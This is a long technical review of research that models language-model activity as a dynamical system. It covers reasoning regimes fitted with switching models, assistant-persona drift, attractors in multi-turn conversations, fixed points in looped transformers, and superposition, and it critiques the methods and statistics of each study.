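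Harrasse and colleagues replaced PCA with CEBRA, a contrastive encoder that neuroscientists developed for neural recordings. It is a small network that turns the language model's activity for each sentence into a point. Training pulls the points for neighbouring sentences together and pushes apart those for distant sentences or different problems. They then fitted an SLDS to the points and chose the number of regimes with a penalised score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). They also give a formal condition under which the encoder should predict better than PCA, but the derivation compares upper limits on the two errors, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

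Each cell in the table gives the base model's value first and the reasoning model's second. In the "regimes in use" figure, a rarely used regime counts as less than one.

| Pair | Regimes in use | Probability of staying | Distance from uniform switching | Staying probability minus 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.60 |
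| Qwen, 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Qwen/QwQ, 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.61 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence hardly changes in two of the four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues put more weight on the distance from uniform switching, which rises in all four. They describe this as more differentiated transition structure. For one row of the transition matrix, the distance is

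½ Σⱼ |Tᵢⱼ − 1/K|,

where K is the number of regimes. If staying is the only outcome with a probability above 1/K, this is exactly the staying probability minus 1/K. The last column shows that this simple difference reproduces the reported values almost perfectly. The measure therefore adds very little to the two columns before it. For the smaller Qwen pairs, it rises because the reasoning models have more regimes, not because their switching follows a more definite order.

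The number of regimes BIC selects depends partly on the amount of text. With ten times as many sentences, an extra regime improves the fit by about ten times as much. The BIC penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of sentences, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 sentences raises it by 25%. Reasoning models usually write longer chains, and none of the paper's controls matches the number of sentences.

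Persistence also depends on the number of regimes, as Harrasse and colleagues prove. If a regime that is active half the time and has a staying probability of 0.9 is split into two identical copies, and the system chooses between them at random, the overall probability of staying drops by 0.225 even though the predictions don't change. Comparisons with the same number of regimes are therefore more informative. Harrasse and colleagues compared pairs of base and reasoning models using five regimes and only the maths problems that both models in a pair had solved. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, an average visit to a regime lasted 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model. In the smallest pair, the figures were 2.2 and 4.7.

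That is a large difference, and correctness can't explain it. But visits are still measured in sentences. If a reasoning model spreads the same work over three times as many sentences, by restating and rechecking its steps, every visit becomes three times as long even though the work is organised the same way. It would help to know what share of a chain each visit takes up.

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding whole chains of reasoning may encourage a language model to keep to one strategy, which would make regimes last longer. That explanation does not fit three of their four pairs well, because the reasoning models in those pairs learned by imitating another model's text instead of from rewards. In one experiment, Harrasse and colleagues trained Llama 8B on 100,000 chains written by another model and examined it during training. The number of regimes in use rose early, from 2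 to 9 on the harder maths problems, but the probability of staying in the same regime fell. They suggest that regimes may need longer or fuller training to become persistent.

For the three smaller pairs, the figures in the table come from the last layer, although the paper argues against using late layers because activity there mostly reflects the next token. Averages that include a middle layer are similar, so the choice of layer probably doesn't change the overall conclusion.

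### Does the encoder create the persistence?

An encoder that learns to place neighbouring sentences close together could create lasting regimes by itself. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by training the encoder instead on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same chain. Averaged over three pairs of language models and four sets of questions, the base models' probability of staying in the same regime fell from 0.66 to 0.58, while the reasoning models' fell from 0.81 to 0.79. The reasoning model still had the higher value in all 12 comparisons. The ordinary encoder therefore added some persistence, mainly to the base models, but did not create the difference between base and reasoning models.

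Even with random pairs, regimes could persist for another reason. Both sentences in a pair come from the same chain, so the encoder can do well just by encoding which problem the text is about. Sentences about the same problem would then tend to share a regime, whatever their order.

Another of the paper's controls suggests that this happens in at least one language model. Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each chain before fitting the switching model. If five equally common regimes came in random order, an average visit would last 1.25 sentences. In the base version of Llama, shuffling shortened visits from 6.5 sentences to 4.6 on the easier maths problems and from 3.9 to 3.7 on the harder ones, so much of this persistence can't come from the order of the reasoning. Order matters more in the reasoning version of the smallest Qwen model, where visits on the easier problems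 fell from 6.1 sentences to 2.1.

When Harrasse and colleagues used PCA, which involves no pairs of sentences, they still found a difference between base and reasoning models, but the regimes were much less persistent and the chains broke into many short visits. So we shouldn't treat the length of a visit as a property of the language model alone.

Shuffling also made the switching model predict worse than a single linear rule, which Harrasse and colleagues take as support for their regimes. But the noisy rotation showed that shuffling is a weak control. The gains on unshuffled chains are more informative, and they are small. Switching raised the one-step R² by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule in the two sets of maths problems for which the paper gives figures. The gain was larger for the base model in all six comparisons, averaging 0.080 against 0.048 for the reasoning models. If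 reasoning training had made activity switch more clearly between separate rules, one would expect the reasoning models to show the larger gains.

Even those gains may be too high, because Harrasse and colleagues infer the regime at each sentence from the whole chain, including the sentences that come after it. Neither they nor Carson and Reisizadeh repeated the analysis on chains simulated from a single linear rule, which would be a stronger control.

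Harrasse and colleagues also checked whether the next regime depends only on the present one. If it does, squaring the matrix of one-step probabilities should give the two-step probabilities. The match was fairly close for the reasoning models, but this test is easy to pass. For the rotating point cut into four arcs, the true chance of being in the same arc two steps later is 0.867, and the squared matrix gives 0.871.

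They give better evidence than Carson and Reisizadeh of what the regimes mean. They had a separate language model label each sentence by its role, such as checking earlier work or giving the final answer. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed or managed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Final answers had a regime largely of their own, while planning and setting up the problem were spread over several. An observer could use these regimes to track the kind of reasoning under way, although labelling the text directly would serve the same purpose when the text is available.

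### Swapping labels and changing activity

Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their experiments as causal, but only one changes the activity inside a language model. The other, the state swap, keeps the recorded activity and the fitted linear rules but shuffles which rule applies to which regime. This makes the predictions much worse, which shows that the rules differ and each suits its own part of the data. A single rotation divided into four arcs, with a rule fitted to each, would pass the same test.

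The other experiment, which they call policy transplantation, does change activity. Every 20 tokens, they take the base model's last-layer activity, pass it through the encoder trained on the reasoning model, and find the nearest regime. They then look up the most likely next regime and push the activity in the direction that the fitted rules associate with that regime. Because the regimes are persistent, the most likely next regime is usually the current one. Most of the pushes should therefore favour staying in the current regime, even though the aim is to transfer a sequence of reasoning stages.

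The push has a length of 8 when the activity vector's length is at least 10, and 80% of the vector's length otherwise. The fitted model determines only the direction of the push, so the size of the change it predicts has no effect.

They tested the method on 255 problems that the base models had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight new attempts with the pushes, the base models solved between 22% and 60% of the problems in each set, and about 92 problems (36%) overall. The paper counts the score without the pushes as zero because the problems were chosen for those eight failures.

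A second run without the pushes would probably solve some of the problems too. If a language model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and then a 34% chance of solving it at least once in the next eight. At a success rate of 10%, that second chance is 57%. Luck could account for most or all of the improvement. Harrasse and colleagues report no new run without the pushes, and no run with pushes of the same size in random directions. They also measure only whether the answers are correct, so we don't learn whether the activity entered the regime that the fitted model predicted.

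### Stopping unpromising chains

A switching model could be useful even if its regimes are not real stable states. Harrasse and colleagues estimated how often each regime occurs in reasoning chains that lead to correct or incorrect answers, and used these estimates to choose among unfinished chains. Their method, PrefixGuard, starts four chains and stops them after a quarter of the token budget. It finishes the one with the best score, generates some new chains and picks a final answer. The score combines several measures, including the time spent in regimes associated with failure.

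PrefixGuard was more accurate than self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several reasoning chains, in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and question set. The average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 12.5 points, and the one loss was 2.1 points.

The question sets had only 18 to 50 problems each, and the largest gain came from a set of 21. PrefixGuard also learned from chains already marked as correct or incorrect, an advantage that self-consistency lacks. A simple classifier trained on the same activity and marks would be a better comparison. If it did as well as PrefixGuard, the regimes would be unnecessary for this purpose.

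Harrasse and colleagues say their findings may not extend to tool use, long-term planning or other agentic tasks. Carson and Reisizadeh also studied only written reasoning. For longer interactions, researchers have mostly tracked one direction in state space instead of fitting a full switching model.

### Drift over a conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how language models slip out of their role as a helpful assistant. They had three language models play 275 characters and recorded the average activity for each. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activity across characters to the activity of the ordinary assistant. They then tracked activity along this axis in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The activity stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing, but moved away when the user was distressed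 or pressed the language model about its own nature.

The user's messages seem to drive much of this drift, even though it looks like a slow change of internal state. Lu and colleagues could predict the position along the axis from the latest user message alone, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. The message barely predicted the change in position since the previous turn (R² of 0.10), and they concluded that the latest message matters more than the previous position. That is plausible, but they didn't test the previous position as a predictor alongside the message. Each message also responds to the earlier conversation, so it reflects some of that history.

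They also changed the activity directly. If v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a minimum position on it, their rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If v has length 1, the position along it is 2 and the minimum is 5, the correction adds 3v. If the position is already above the minimum, the correction does nothing. Applying it at every token in several layers reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with little effect on general ability, so the axis affects behaviour. But because the correction is always active, the experiment can't show whether activity would return to the assistant end by itself after a brief push.

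A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers using a language model's activity. After several turns of a conversation about the model's own consciousness, the classifier labelled factual answers on that subject as non-factual and vice versa, while it still classified answers to general science questions correctly. The labels also reversed when the researchers replayed another model's conversation. When a script presented both sides of an argument, the classification switched back and forth between them.

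Regimes fitted at the start of a conversation may not apply later, because the directions an encoder uses can change meaning. The encoder could then indicate a change of regime when only those meanings have changed. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing activity along one direction can have very different effects at different turns, so a single perturbation test may not be enough.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, make a stronger claim about attractors, but they measured the text of the replies instead of activity. They had copies of the same language model debate each other for 20 turns. The conversations started out alike and ended in regions that differed between language models. To show this, they divided the average squared distance between two language models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treated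 any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance includes the spread of both groups, so two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Five of their eight language models score about 2 or less. They also repeated some debates with different random seeds and got similar endpoints, which is better evidence that the endpoints are reproducible.

### Switching in lists and tool use

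The clearest perturbation test of switching uses a much simpler task. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five small language models to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the language models tended to name several related animals, such as sea creatures, before moving to another group.

A classifier could predict from the activity just before each animal's name whether the group was about to change. It scored 0.72 for Gemma-2-9B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test groups were absent from the classifier's training data, so it had to rely on something common to switches in general. Activity also moved steadily along the classifier's direction as a group went on. This suggests that switches build up gradually, rather than occurring when random fluctuations push the activity out of a stable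 state.

Leckie and colleagues then pushed Gemma's activity along this direction while it wrote its list. The share of animals that began a new group rose from 0.29 to 0.70, and a push in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.07. The average run within a group was about 3.4 animals without a push, 1.4 with the first push and 14 with the opposite one. They compared these pushes with random ones of the same size, a control that the transplant experiment lacked. The effect varied between language models and layers, and pushes in the opposite direction worked less well on Llama 8B.

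This establishes that the direction helps control switching, but the pushes continued throughout the list. In another experiment, they pushed activity towards a particular group, and with the best settings the next animal belonged to that group 68% of the time. They did not check whether the language model stayed with that group after the push ended, as it should if the group were an attractor.

Work on tool-using agents is further from a switching model. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, describes an agent as switching between generating text and running a tool, but the software's design defines these two modes, so they don't have to be inferred from activity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect from an agent's activity whether it needs a tool, even when the agent fails to call one. The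 probe could help predict errors, but it uses activity from a single moment.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tracked agents' behaviour over coding sessions of thousands of steps and found that some agents drifted away from their usual assistant manner. When the software replaced a long history with a shorter summary, the drift hardly changed, with an average difference of −0.03 over 169 such events. The drift can apparently persist without most of the original text, perhaps because the summary keeps its tone.

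*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) offers a better setting for testing a switching model. The agent exchanges text with a simulated tool whose behaviour depends on a hidden finite-state machine, so the researchers know the true state at every step. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a linear probe could recover part of this state from the model's activity when the agent acted. When the state was a count that restarted after every five, the probe scored 0.52 to 0.57 over eight steps, regardless of model size. Researchers who fitted a switching model to such an agent could compare the regimes it found with the machine's true states.

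## Fixed points across the layers and loops of a language model

A language model's residual stream changes from one layer to the next, on a faster time scale than sentences or conversation turns. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated these changes as the steps of a dynamical system. They ran 1,000 short texts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's 4,096-number vector at two places in each of the 32 layers, giving 64 steps.

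For each of the 4,096 numbers, the correlation across texts between its values at one step and at the next was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. Some continuity is expected because a layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Even an update that is uncorrelated with the present value, and has three-quarters of its standard deviation, leaves a correlation of 0.8.

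They also plotted each number against its rate of change and counted the turns in the path. The average was 10.74 turns over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken the pattern to unstable periodic orbits. But any signal that rises and falls will turn in such a plot, because the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A random walk of the same length makes about 11 turns if the rate at each step is calculated from the steps on either side. The residual stream is a running sum, as a random walk is, so a random walk is a fairer comparison than shuffled layers, and by that comparison the turns are not evidence of orbits.

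In two dimensions, the path curved through the early layers, then straightened, with longer steps. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether activity would return to this path after they moved it to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. They used a single short prompt. Activity recovered best when they moved it at layers 7, 15 and 23. After a move at layer 0, it often ended up far from the usual path. A move at layer 31 had an even larger effect, though hardly any of the network was left to correct it. Their abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, which matches these results only loosely. Each replacement vector also had average values along every direction except the two in the plot, so a return to the path there doesn't show that the rest of the activity recovered.

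### One matrix for every layer

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) tested how well a single linear rule, hₗ₊₁ ≈ Ahₗ, describes all the steps between layers. They fitted a separate matrix A for each of 57 exam subjects, in seven Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rule explained about 99% of the variance across most of the interior layers, 73% at the last step and none at the first.

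These scores are high mainly because activity changes slowly. On five of the subjects, the rule's average error was 19.0% of the length of the state vector, compared with 24.5% for guessing no change. Kayal and Dashti's score is 1 minus the square of this error, so errors of those sizes would score 0.96 and 0.94. The rule does predict some of the change, but a score of 0.99 is a poor measure of how much.

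A acts mainly on directions that are specific to each subject. When Kayal and Dashti split a subject's questions into two halves and fitted each half separately, the two results were each other's best match 97% of the time. They did not check whether a subject's average activity would identify it equally well, or change any activity to see whether the model uses these directions. The fit also does not show where activity might settle. The rule has no constant term, so its only fixed point is zero activity unless A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1.

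### Why ordinary layers have no obvious fixed point

Suppose a network has two layers and its state is a single number, h. The first layer maps h to 0.5h, and the second maps h to 0.5h + 1. The first leaves only 0 unchanged and the second leaves only 2 unchanged, so no value is a fixed point of both. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed point would have to be a state that 32 different layers all leave unchanged. The process also stops after the last layer, whereas an attractor is defined by where activity goes given unlimited time. Researchers can still measure whether two nearby states move closer together from layer to layer, but this can happen even when there is no fixed point for them to settle at.

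Applying the same two layers repeatedly solves the problem. Together they change h to 0.25h + 1, which has a stable fixed point at 4/3. From there, the first layer changes h to 2/3, and the second changes it back to 4/3. The state therefore looks constant when measured once per loop, but it alternates between these two values indefinitely when measured after every layer.

A looped language model does the same thing with much larger layers. In most designs, a few ordinary layers process the text, a block of layers then runs repeatedly, and a few more layers turn the result into a prediction. The state consists of the vectors for every token, and the text stays the same while the loop runs, so the state is complete, unlike the vector at the end of a sentence.

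### Three models that settle and one that drifts

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four looped reasoning language models for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). They treated the state after loop 128 as an approximate fixed point and measured how far each earlier state was from it.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Re-reads the text at each loop | Over 128 loops |
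|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 on average | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 on average | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | No | Drifts |

The distance must be zero at loop 128 for any model, so only how early it falls is informative. In the first three models it fell quickly and stayed low. Ouro's state kept moving, although its steps became small. Small steps don't guarantee convergence. If the nth step has length 1/n, the hundredth is 0.01, but the total distance travelled grows without limit, and the state still travels about 0.69 between loops 64 and 128.

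As in the two-layer example, each layer in a settled loop has its own fixed point. Blayney and colleagues prove this, and they show that activity in the retrofitted Llama follows the same closed path on every pass through the loop. The attention patterns settle too, so each layer performs the same operation on every pass. A recording made after every layer would therefore look like a limit cycle, even though the state after any given layer stays the same from one pass to the next.

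Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, applied a looser test to eight models. They counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. By this test, 98% to 100% of tokens settled in the three models that re-read the text. In the two base versions of Ouro, 10% to 19% settled in the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 93% to 96% in the one with 2.6 billion. So a model that reads the text only once need not drift. However, a token whose nth step had length 1/n would soon pass this test too, and the larger Ouro might still drift if it ran for 128 loops instead of six.

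### Why re-reading the text helps

To separate the effects of design from those of training, Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer models with random weights. Feeding the text back in at every loop made most designs stable, and none were stable without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps, which rescale the activity, was unstable even with the text fed back in.

Part of the reason can be seen by splitting the update into a linear part and the rest:

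hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Be + R(hₜ, e),

where e represents the text and R contains everything nonlinear. If the model doesn't re-read the text, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part never shrinks a difference between two states. If it does, A can be smaller. The usual measure is the spectral radius, the size of A's largest eigenvalue, and below 1 the linear part alone makes differences fade. Blayney and colleagues found values of 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 for two other retrofitted models, and 0.24 for Huginn.

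The value for Huginn should not be compared with the others. Huginn and Ouro normalise the residual stream itself, so the equation doesn't hold for them, as Blayney and colleagues point out. Even where it does hold, the spectral radius of A leaves out R. For example, the rule

h → 0.5h + tanh(h)

has a linear part of only 0.5, but its fixed point at 0 is unstable, and it has two stable fixed points near −1.9 and 1.9. So a value of about 0.5 doesn't guarantee that a loop has just one resting place, and it doesn't rule out a pair of states like the worm model's.

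A more controlled experiment supports the link between A and stability. Blayney and colleagues trained several small versions of Parcae that differed only in A, which they replaced with a single number. When this number was 0.25, the model's predictions stayed equally good up to 128 loops, although it was trained with at most 16. When it was 1, the model's activity kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond the training range.

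### Tokens that settle late, circle or drift

Tokens settle after different numbers of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as settled once its vector changed by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens often settled before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with how many loops it took to settle.

Huang and colleagues also describe a practical test of convergence. At each loop, a token's attention normally reads what the earlier tokens stored during that same loop. If those tokens have settled, reading what they stored in their last loop should work just as well. This substitution hardly affects Huginn's score on school maths problems, but Ouro's collapses. The score of a model that Huang and colleagues had trained at a single fixed depth also fell, from 50.6 to 21.2. This test gives better evidence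 than a distance plot because it shows whether the remaining movement affects the answer.

For some tokens, the activity never settles at a fixed point. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, shows a few tokens whose activity follows an orbit, such as the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette. The activity of others, including the word "wrong" in another prompt, drifts steadily in one direction. The paper suggests that orbits might help with arithmetic and other reasoning, and that the model might use drift to count loops.

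Blayney and colleagues then measured how common this is. In Huginn, about 0.02% of the tokens in the maths problems failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% when they added the long description of a thoughtful assistant from the original examples of orbits. Blank tokens of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone did not explain the rise. They set the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them. These rare tokens could still be important, and with the long description 2.8% of the problems contained at least one token that failed to reach a fixed point. But in the problem with the largest orbit, most measures of attention-layer activity hardly changed.

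In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) tested whether such motion contributes to the computation, using looped networks that solve puzzles instead of writing text. When a network was near a solution, they removed its slowest oscillation once and let the network continue. It settled sooner and gave the same answer. Performance fell when they kept suppressing an oscillation, starting before the answer had stabilised.

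Both results can be true of the same oscillation, since the network may have nothing left to work out once it is close to a solution. The early result is harder to interpret, because repeatedly interfering with a network mid-calculation might do harm whatever is removed. Suppressing an equally large component that doesn't oscillate would be a useful control.

Park and Rusch also built a network in which each token's activity can rotate without affecting the answer, because the output layer discards the rotation. It solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. By design, some of the rotation does no computing, but in a plot it could look just like the orbits in Huginn, so telling the two apart requires an intervention.

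### Models built to settle

Some networks are designed to reach a fixed point. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) defines a network's output as the solution of z = F(z; x), where x is the input, and finds it with a general equation solver instead of applying a fixed number of layers. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) instead runs a loop until the state stops changing, with shorter steps to damp oscillations.

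*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) combines an ordinary transformer with a solver. The transformer proposes an output, and a smaller module refines it until the output stops changing. The module receives the proposal again at every step, because otherwise it could converge to the same point for every input. During training the proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until the refinement could be left out with little loss. Such a model might have hardly any path to the fixed point left to analyse.

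They call these networks Attractor Models, but like the fixed-point search for small recurrent networks, the solver could stop at an unstable point.

Reaching a fixed point doesn't mean that the answer is right, either. In Park and Rusch's tests, a puzzle solver that halts at a fixed point halted on every Sudoku, and 8.9% of its solutions were wrong. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) describes a loop that converges at once by learning to do nothing. The opposite can happen as well, because the answer may be ready long before the state settles. In most of the models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the first loop had already fixed 76% to 89% of the answer's tokens, and the remaining loops mostly made the model more confident in them. (Huginn was slower, with 33% after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11.)

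Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found a similar problem in small networks trained to add four-digit numbers. Normalising the activity at the end of each update kept it within bounds, but it settled in states that gave wrong sums. Moving the normalisation inside the update preserved accuracy for longer, but the activity eventually grew until the sums failed. To address this, they penalise large eigenvalues of the Jacobian during training. On school maths problems, Ouro's accuracy after eight loops was 20.47% below its peak without the penalty and 8.26% below with it.

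### An answer to one input, or a state that serves many

The six-parameter worm model has the same two fixed points, or resting states, whenever its control signal is off. It would put a worm crawling forward in the same state regardless of the smells, temperatures and textures around it. In a looped language model, the text is part of the update rule, so changing the text moves the fixed point. The settled state encodes the model's response to that text.

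To see the difference, compare the ball in two valleys with the rule

z → 0.5z + x,

where x is the input. This rule settles at 2x wherever it starts, so an input of 1 leads to 2 and an input of 3 leads to 6. There is a perfectly good attractor for every input, but the rule remembers nothing and has no second state to switch to. The ball does have a second state, and stays there after the control signal has stopped. Both systems converge, so convergence alone is no evidence of behavioural switching.

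Starting from many different states with the same input would distinguish the rule, which always ends in the same place, from the ball, which ends in one of two places. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* reports this test for Huginn, which showed the same fixed points, orbits and drifts whatever the starting state. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise up to 50 times as large as the starting state to the models that re-read the text, the models' output changed little.

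The way these models are trained should produce this result. They start each loop from random activity and run it for a varying number of steps, and training penalises them whenever the result is wrong. If the starting state could decide the answer, the model would often be wrong by chance, so training discourages the kind of memory that the worm model has. Ouro instead starts from the text itself. Adding noise four times as large as its starting state made it produce broken or unrelated text, but this noise damages the prompt, so the failure doesn't show that a second attractor exists.

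Each loop is also too brief to sustain a behaviour across tokens. It ends when the model selects a token, and Huginn normally starts the next loop from new random activity. If a looped model spends several sentences checking its work, the text and the stored data that attention reads probably carry that behaviour from token to token. The sentence-level regimes fitted to written reasoning are therefore a closer counterpart to the worm's states than anything inside a single loop.

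A further test would be to let the model's state settle on one text, swap in another text for a few loops, and then restore the first. A model with one attractor per text should return to its original settled state. If it stayed in a different state, that state would depend on the earlier text as well as the current one, just as a worm can keep crawling backward after the stimulus has gone.

Looped transformers can have lasting states when their task requires them. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained 15 tiny networks to judge whether a piece of evidence was positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappeared partway through, so the network had to maintain its decision without it. All 15 networks learned to do this perfectly.

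Many of these networks had two stable states, one for each decision. In the most common type, strong enough evidence against a decision made its fixed point merge with a saddle and vanish, much as a control pulse removes a valley in the worm model. The time needed to switch is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the amount by which the evidence exceeds the threshold, so reducing ε to a quarter doubles the time. Kim calculated the constant of proportionality from the network's equations, without fitting anything, and the measured times agreed with the predictions to within a few percent.

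Identical training did not always produce this mechanism. Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and five switched this way. In one, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and activity circled it before escaping. Another kept both states at every strength of evidence tested. The other three had only one stable state but were as accurate as the rest, perhaps because slowly fading activity can bridge a short gap. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a network has two attractors, even on a task designed around holding a decision.

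*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) is closer to behavioural switching because it examines whether changing the state that enters a loop can make the same weights perform a different operation on the input. Similarly, a worm uses one nervous system to crawl forwards and backwards. The parallel would hold only if the new operation also persisted over later inputs after the intervention ended.

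## Worm neurons and distributed network states

Biologists can trace a component fitted to a worm's activity to specific cells and find those cells again in other worms. In Kato and colleagues' recordings, AVA and AVB have opposite weights in the first component, so a researcher can test that component by silencing or stimulating those cells, then repeat the test in another worm. The first component of a language model's activity traces back to thousands of weights, and a separately trained model has no matching units on which to repeat the test.

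Part of the problem is that the units' order is arbitrary. A transformer's neurons are the hidden units of its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the output doesn't change. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits, and training could end in any of them. Researchers can undo a reordering by comparing what the units respond to.

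They can't always undo a difference in how two networks divide a computation among their units. Suppose two networks must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Network A has one unit that detects "only the first input" and another that detects "only the second", and it adds their outputs. Network B has one unit that detects "at least one input" and another that detects "both", and it subtracts the second unit's output from the first's.

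| Inputs | Correct output | Units in network A | Units in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Network A has the same activity whether it receives no inputs or both, and network B has the same activity for either single input. Each merges two cases that the other keeps separate, so no translation, however complicated, can recover either network's states from the other's.

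Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use this task to help explain the odd result that networks trained on the same difficult tasks sometimes looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. The degree of similarity between two networks' activity is therefore poor evidence of whether they compute the same thing.

Fine-tuning is an exception, because a fine-tuned model starts with the neurons of its base model. Two fine-tuned versions of one model are therefore a better counterpart to two worms than two models trained from scratch. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares base and fine-tuned models neuron by neuron to find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning added. The base and reasoning models in the study of persistent regimes are related in the same way, so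 researchers could match their neurons as well as their regimes.

Even in worms, the activity pattern across many neurons is sometimes more consistent between animals than the activity of a single neuron. The left RIM neuron behaved differently in different animals, while the loops Brennan and Proekt found in population activity carried over to new animals. Something similar may hold for language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) suggest that features, which are directions in a network's activity that represent concepts, have some existence beyond individual models.

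### Three concepts in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Let three concepts have the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point 120° apart. To read a concept from the state, multiply the state by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results.

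| Active concepts | State | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the interference is harmless if the next layer ignores negative readings. When A and B are both active, each appears at half strength. When all three are active, the state is the same as when none are active.

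The scheme therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together. If three concepts are each active independently 1% of the time, two or more are active at once about 0.03% of the time. That rises to 50% if each is active half the time.

Superposition makes both PCA and perturbation tests harder to interpret. If the three concepts are equally common and independent, the activity varies equally in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. PCA also can never return three axes, one for each concept. A push of size 1 along A also lowers the readings of B and C by 0.5, so any of the three could have caused a change in behaviour after the push.

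### Small directions with large effects

PCA can also discard the direction that matters most. Suppose an agent's state has two independent coordinates. One drifts slowly with the topic and has a variance of 100. The other sits near +1 or −1, has a variance of about 1, and determines whether the agent calls a tool. The first principal component holds 99% of the variance. A model of that component could forecast its next value very well and still predict tool calls no better than chance. It would also miss the two stable states, because they lie in the other coordinate.

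Lampinen and colleagues describe the same kind of imbalance in a network trained to compute two yes-or-no functions of the same input, one simple and one complicated. The network computed both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the simple function accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. The leading components showed clear clusters for the simple function and hardly any trace of the complicated one.

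Learning order explains part of the gap. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and training on the complicated function first narrowed the gap. A complicated function also has more than one solution, as networks A and B show. A large network may use several solutions at once, which spreads the function's variance over many directions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test that is stronger because it changes the activity. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated the direction that on average makes a model more likely to produce that token now or later. They then split a concept's overall direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a part built from 16 of these token directions and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance.

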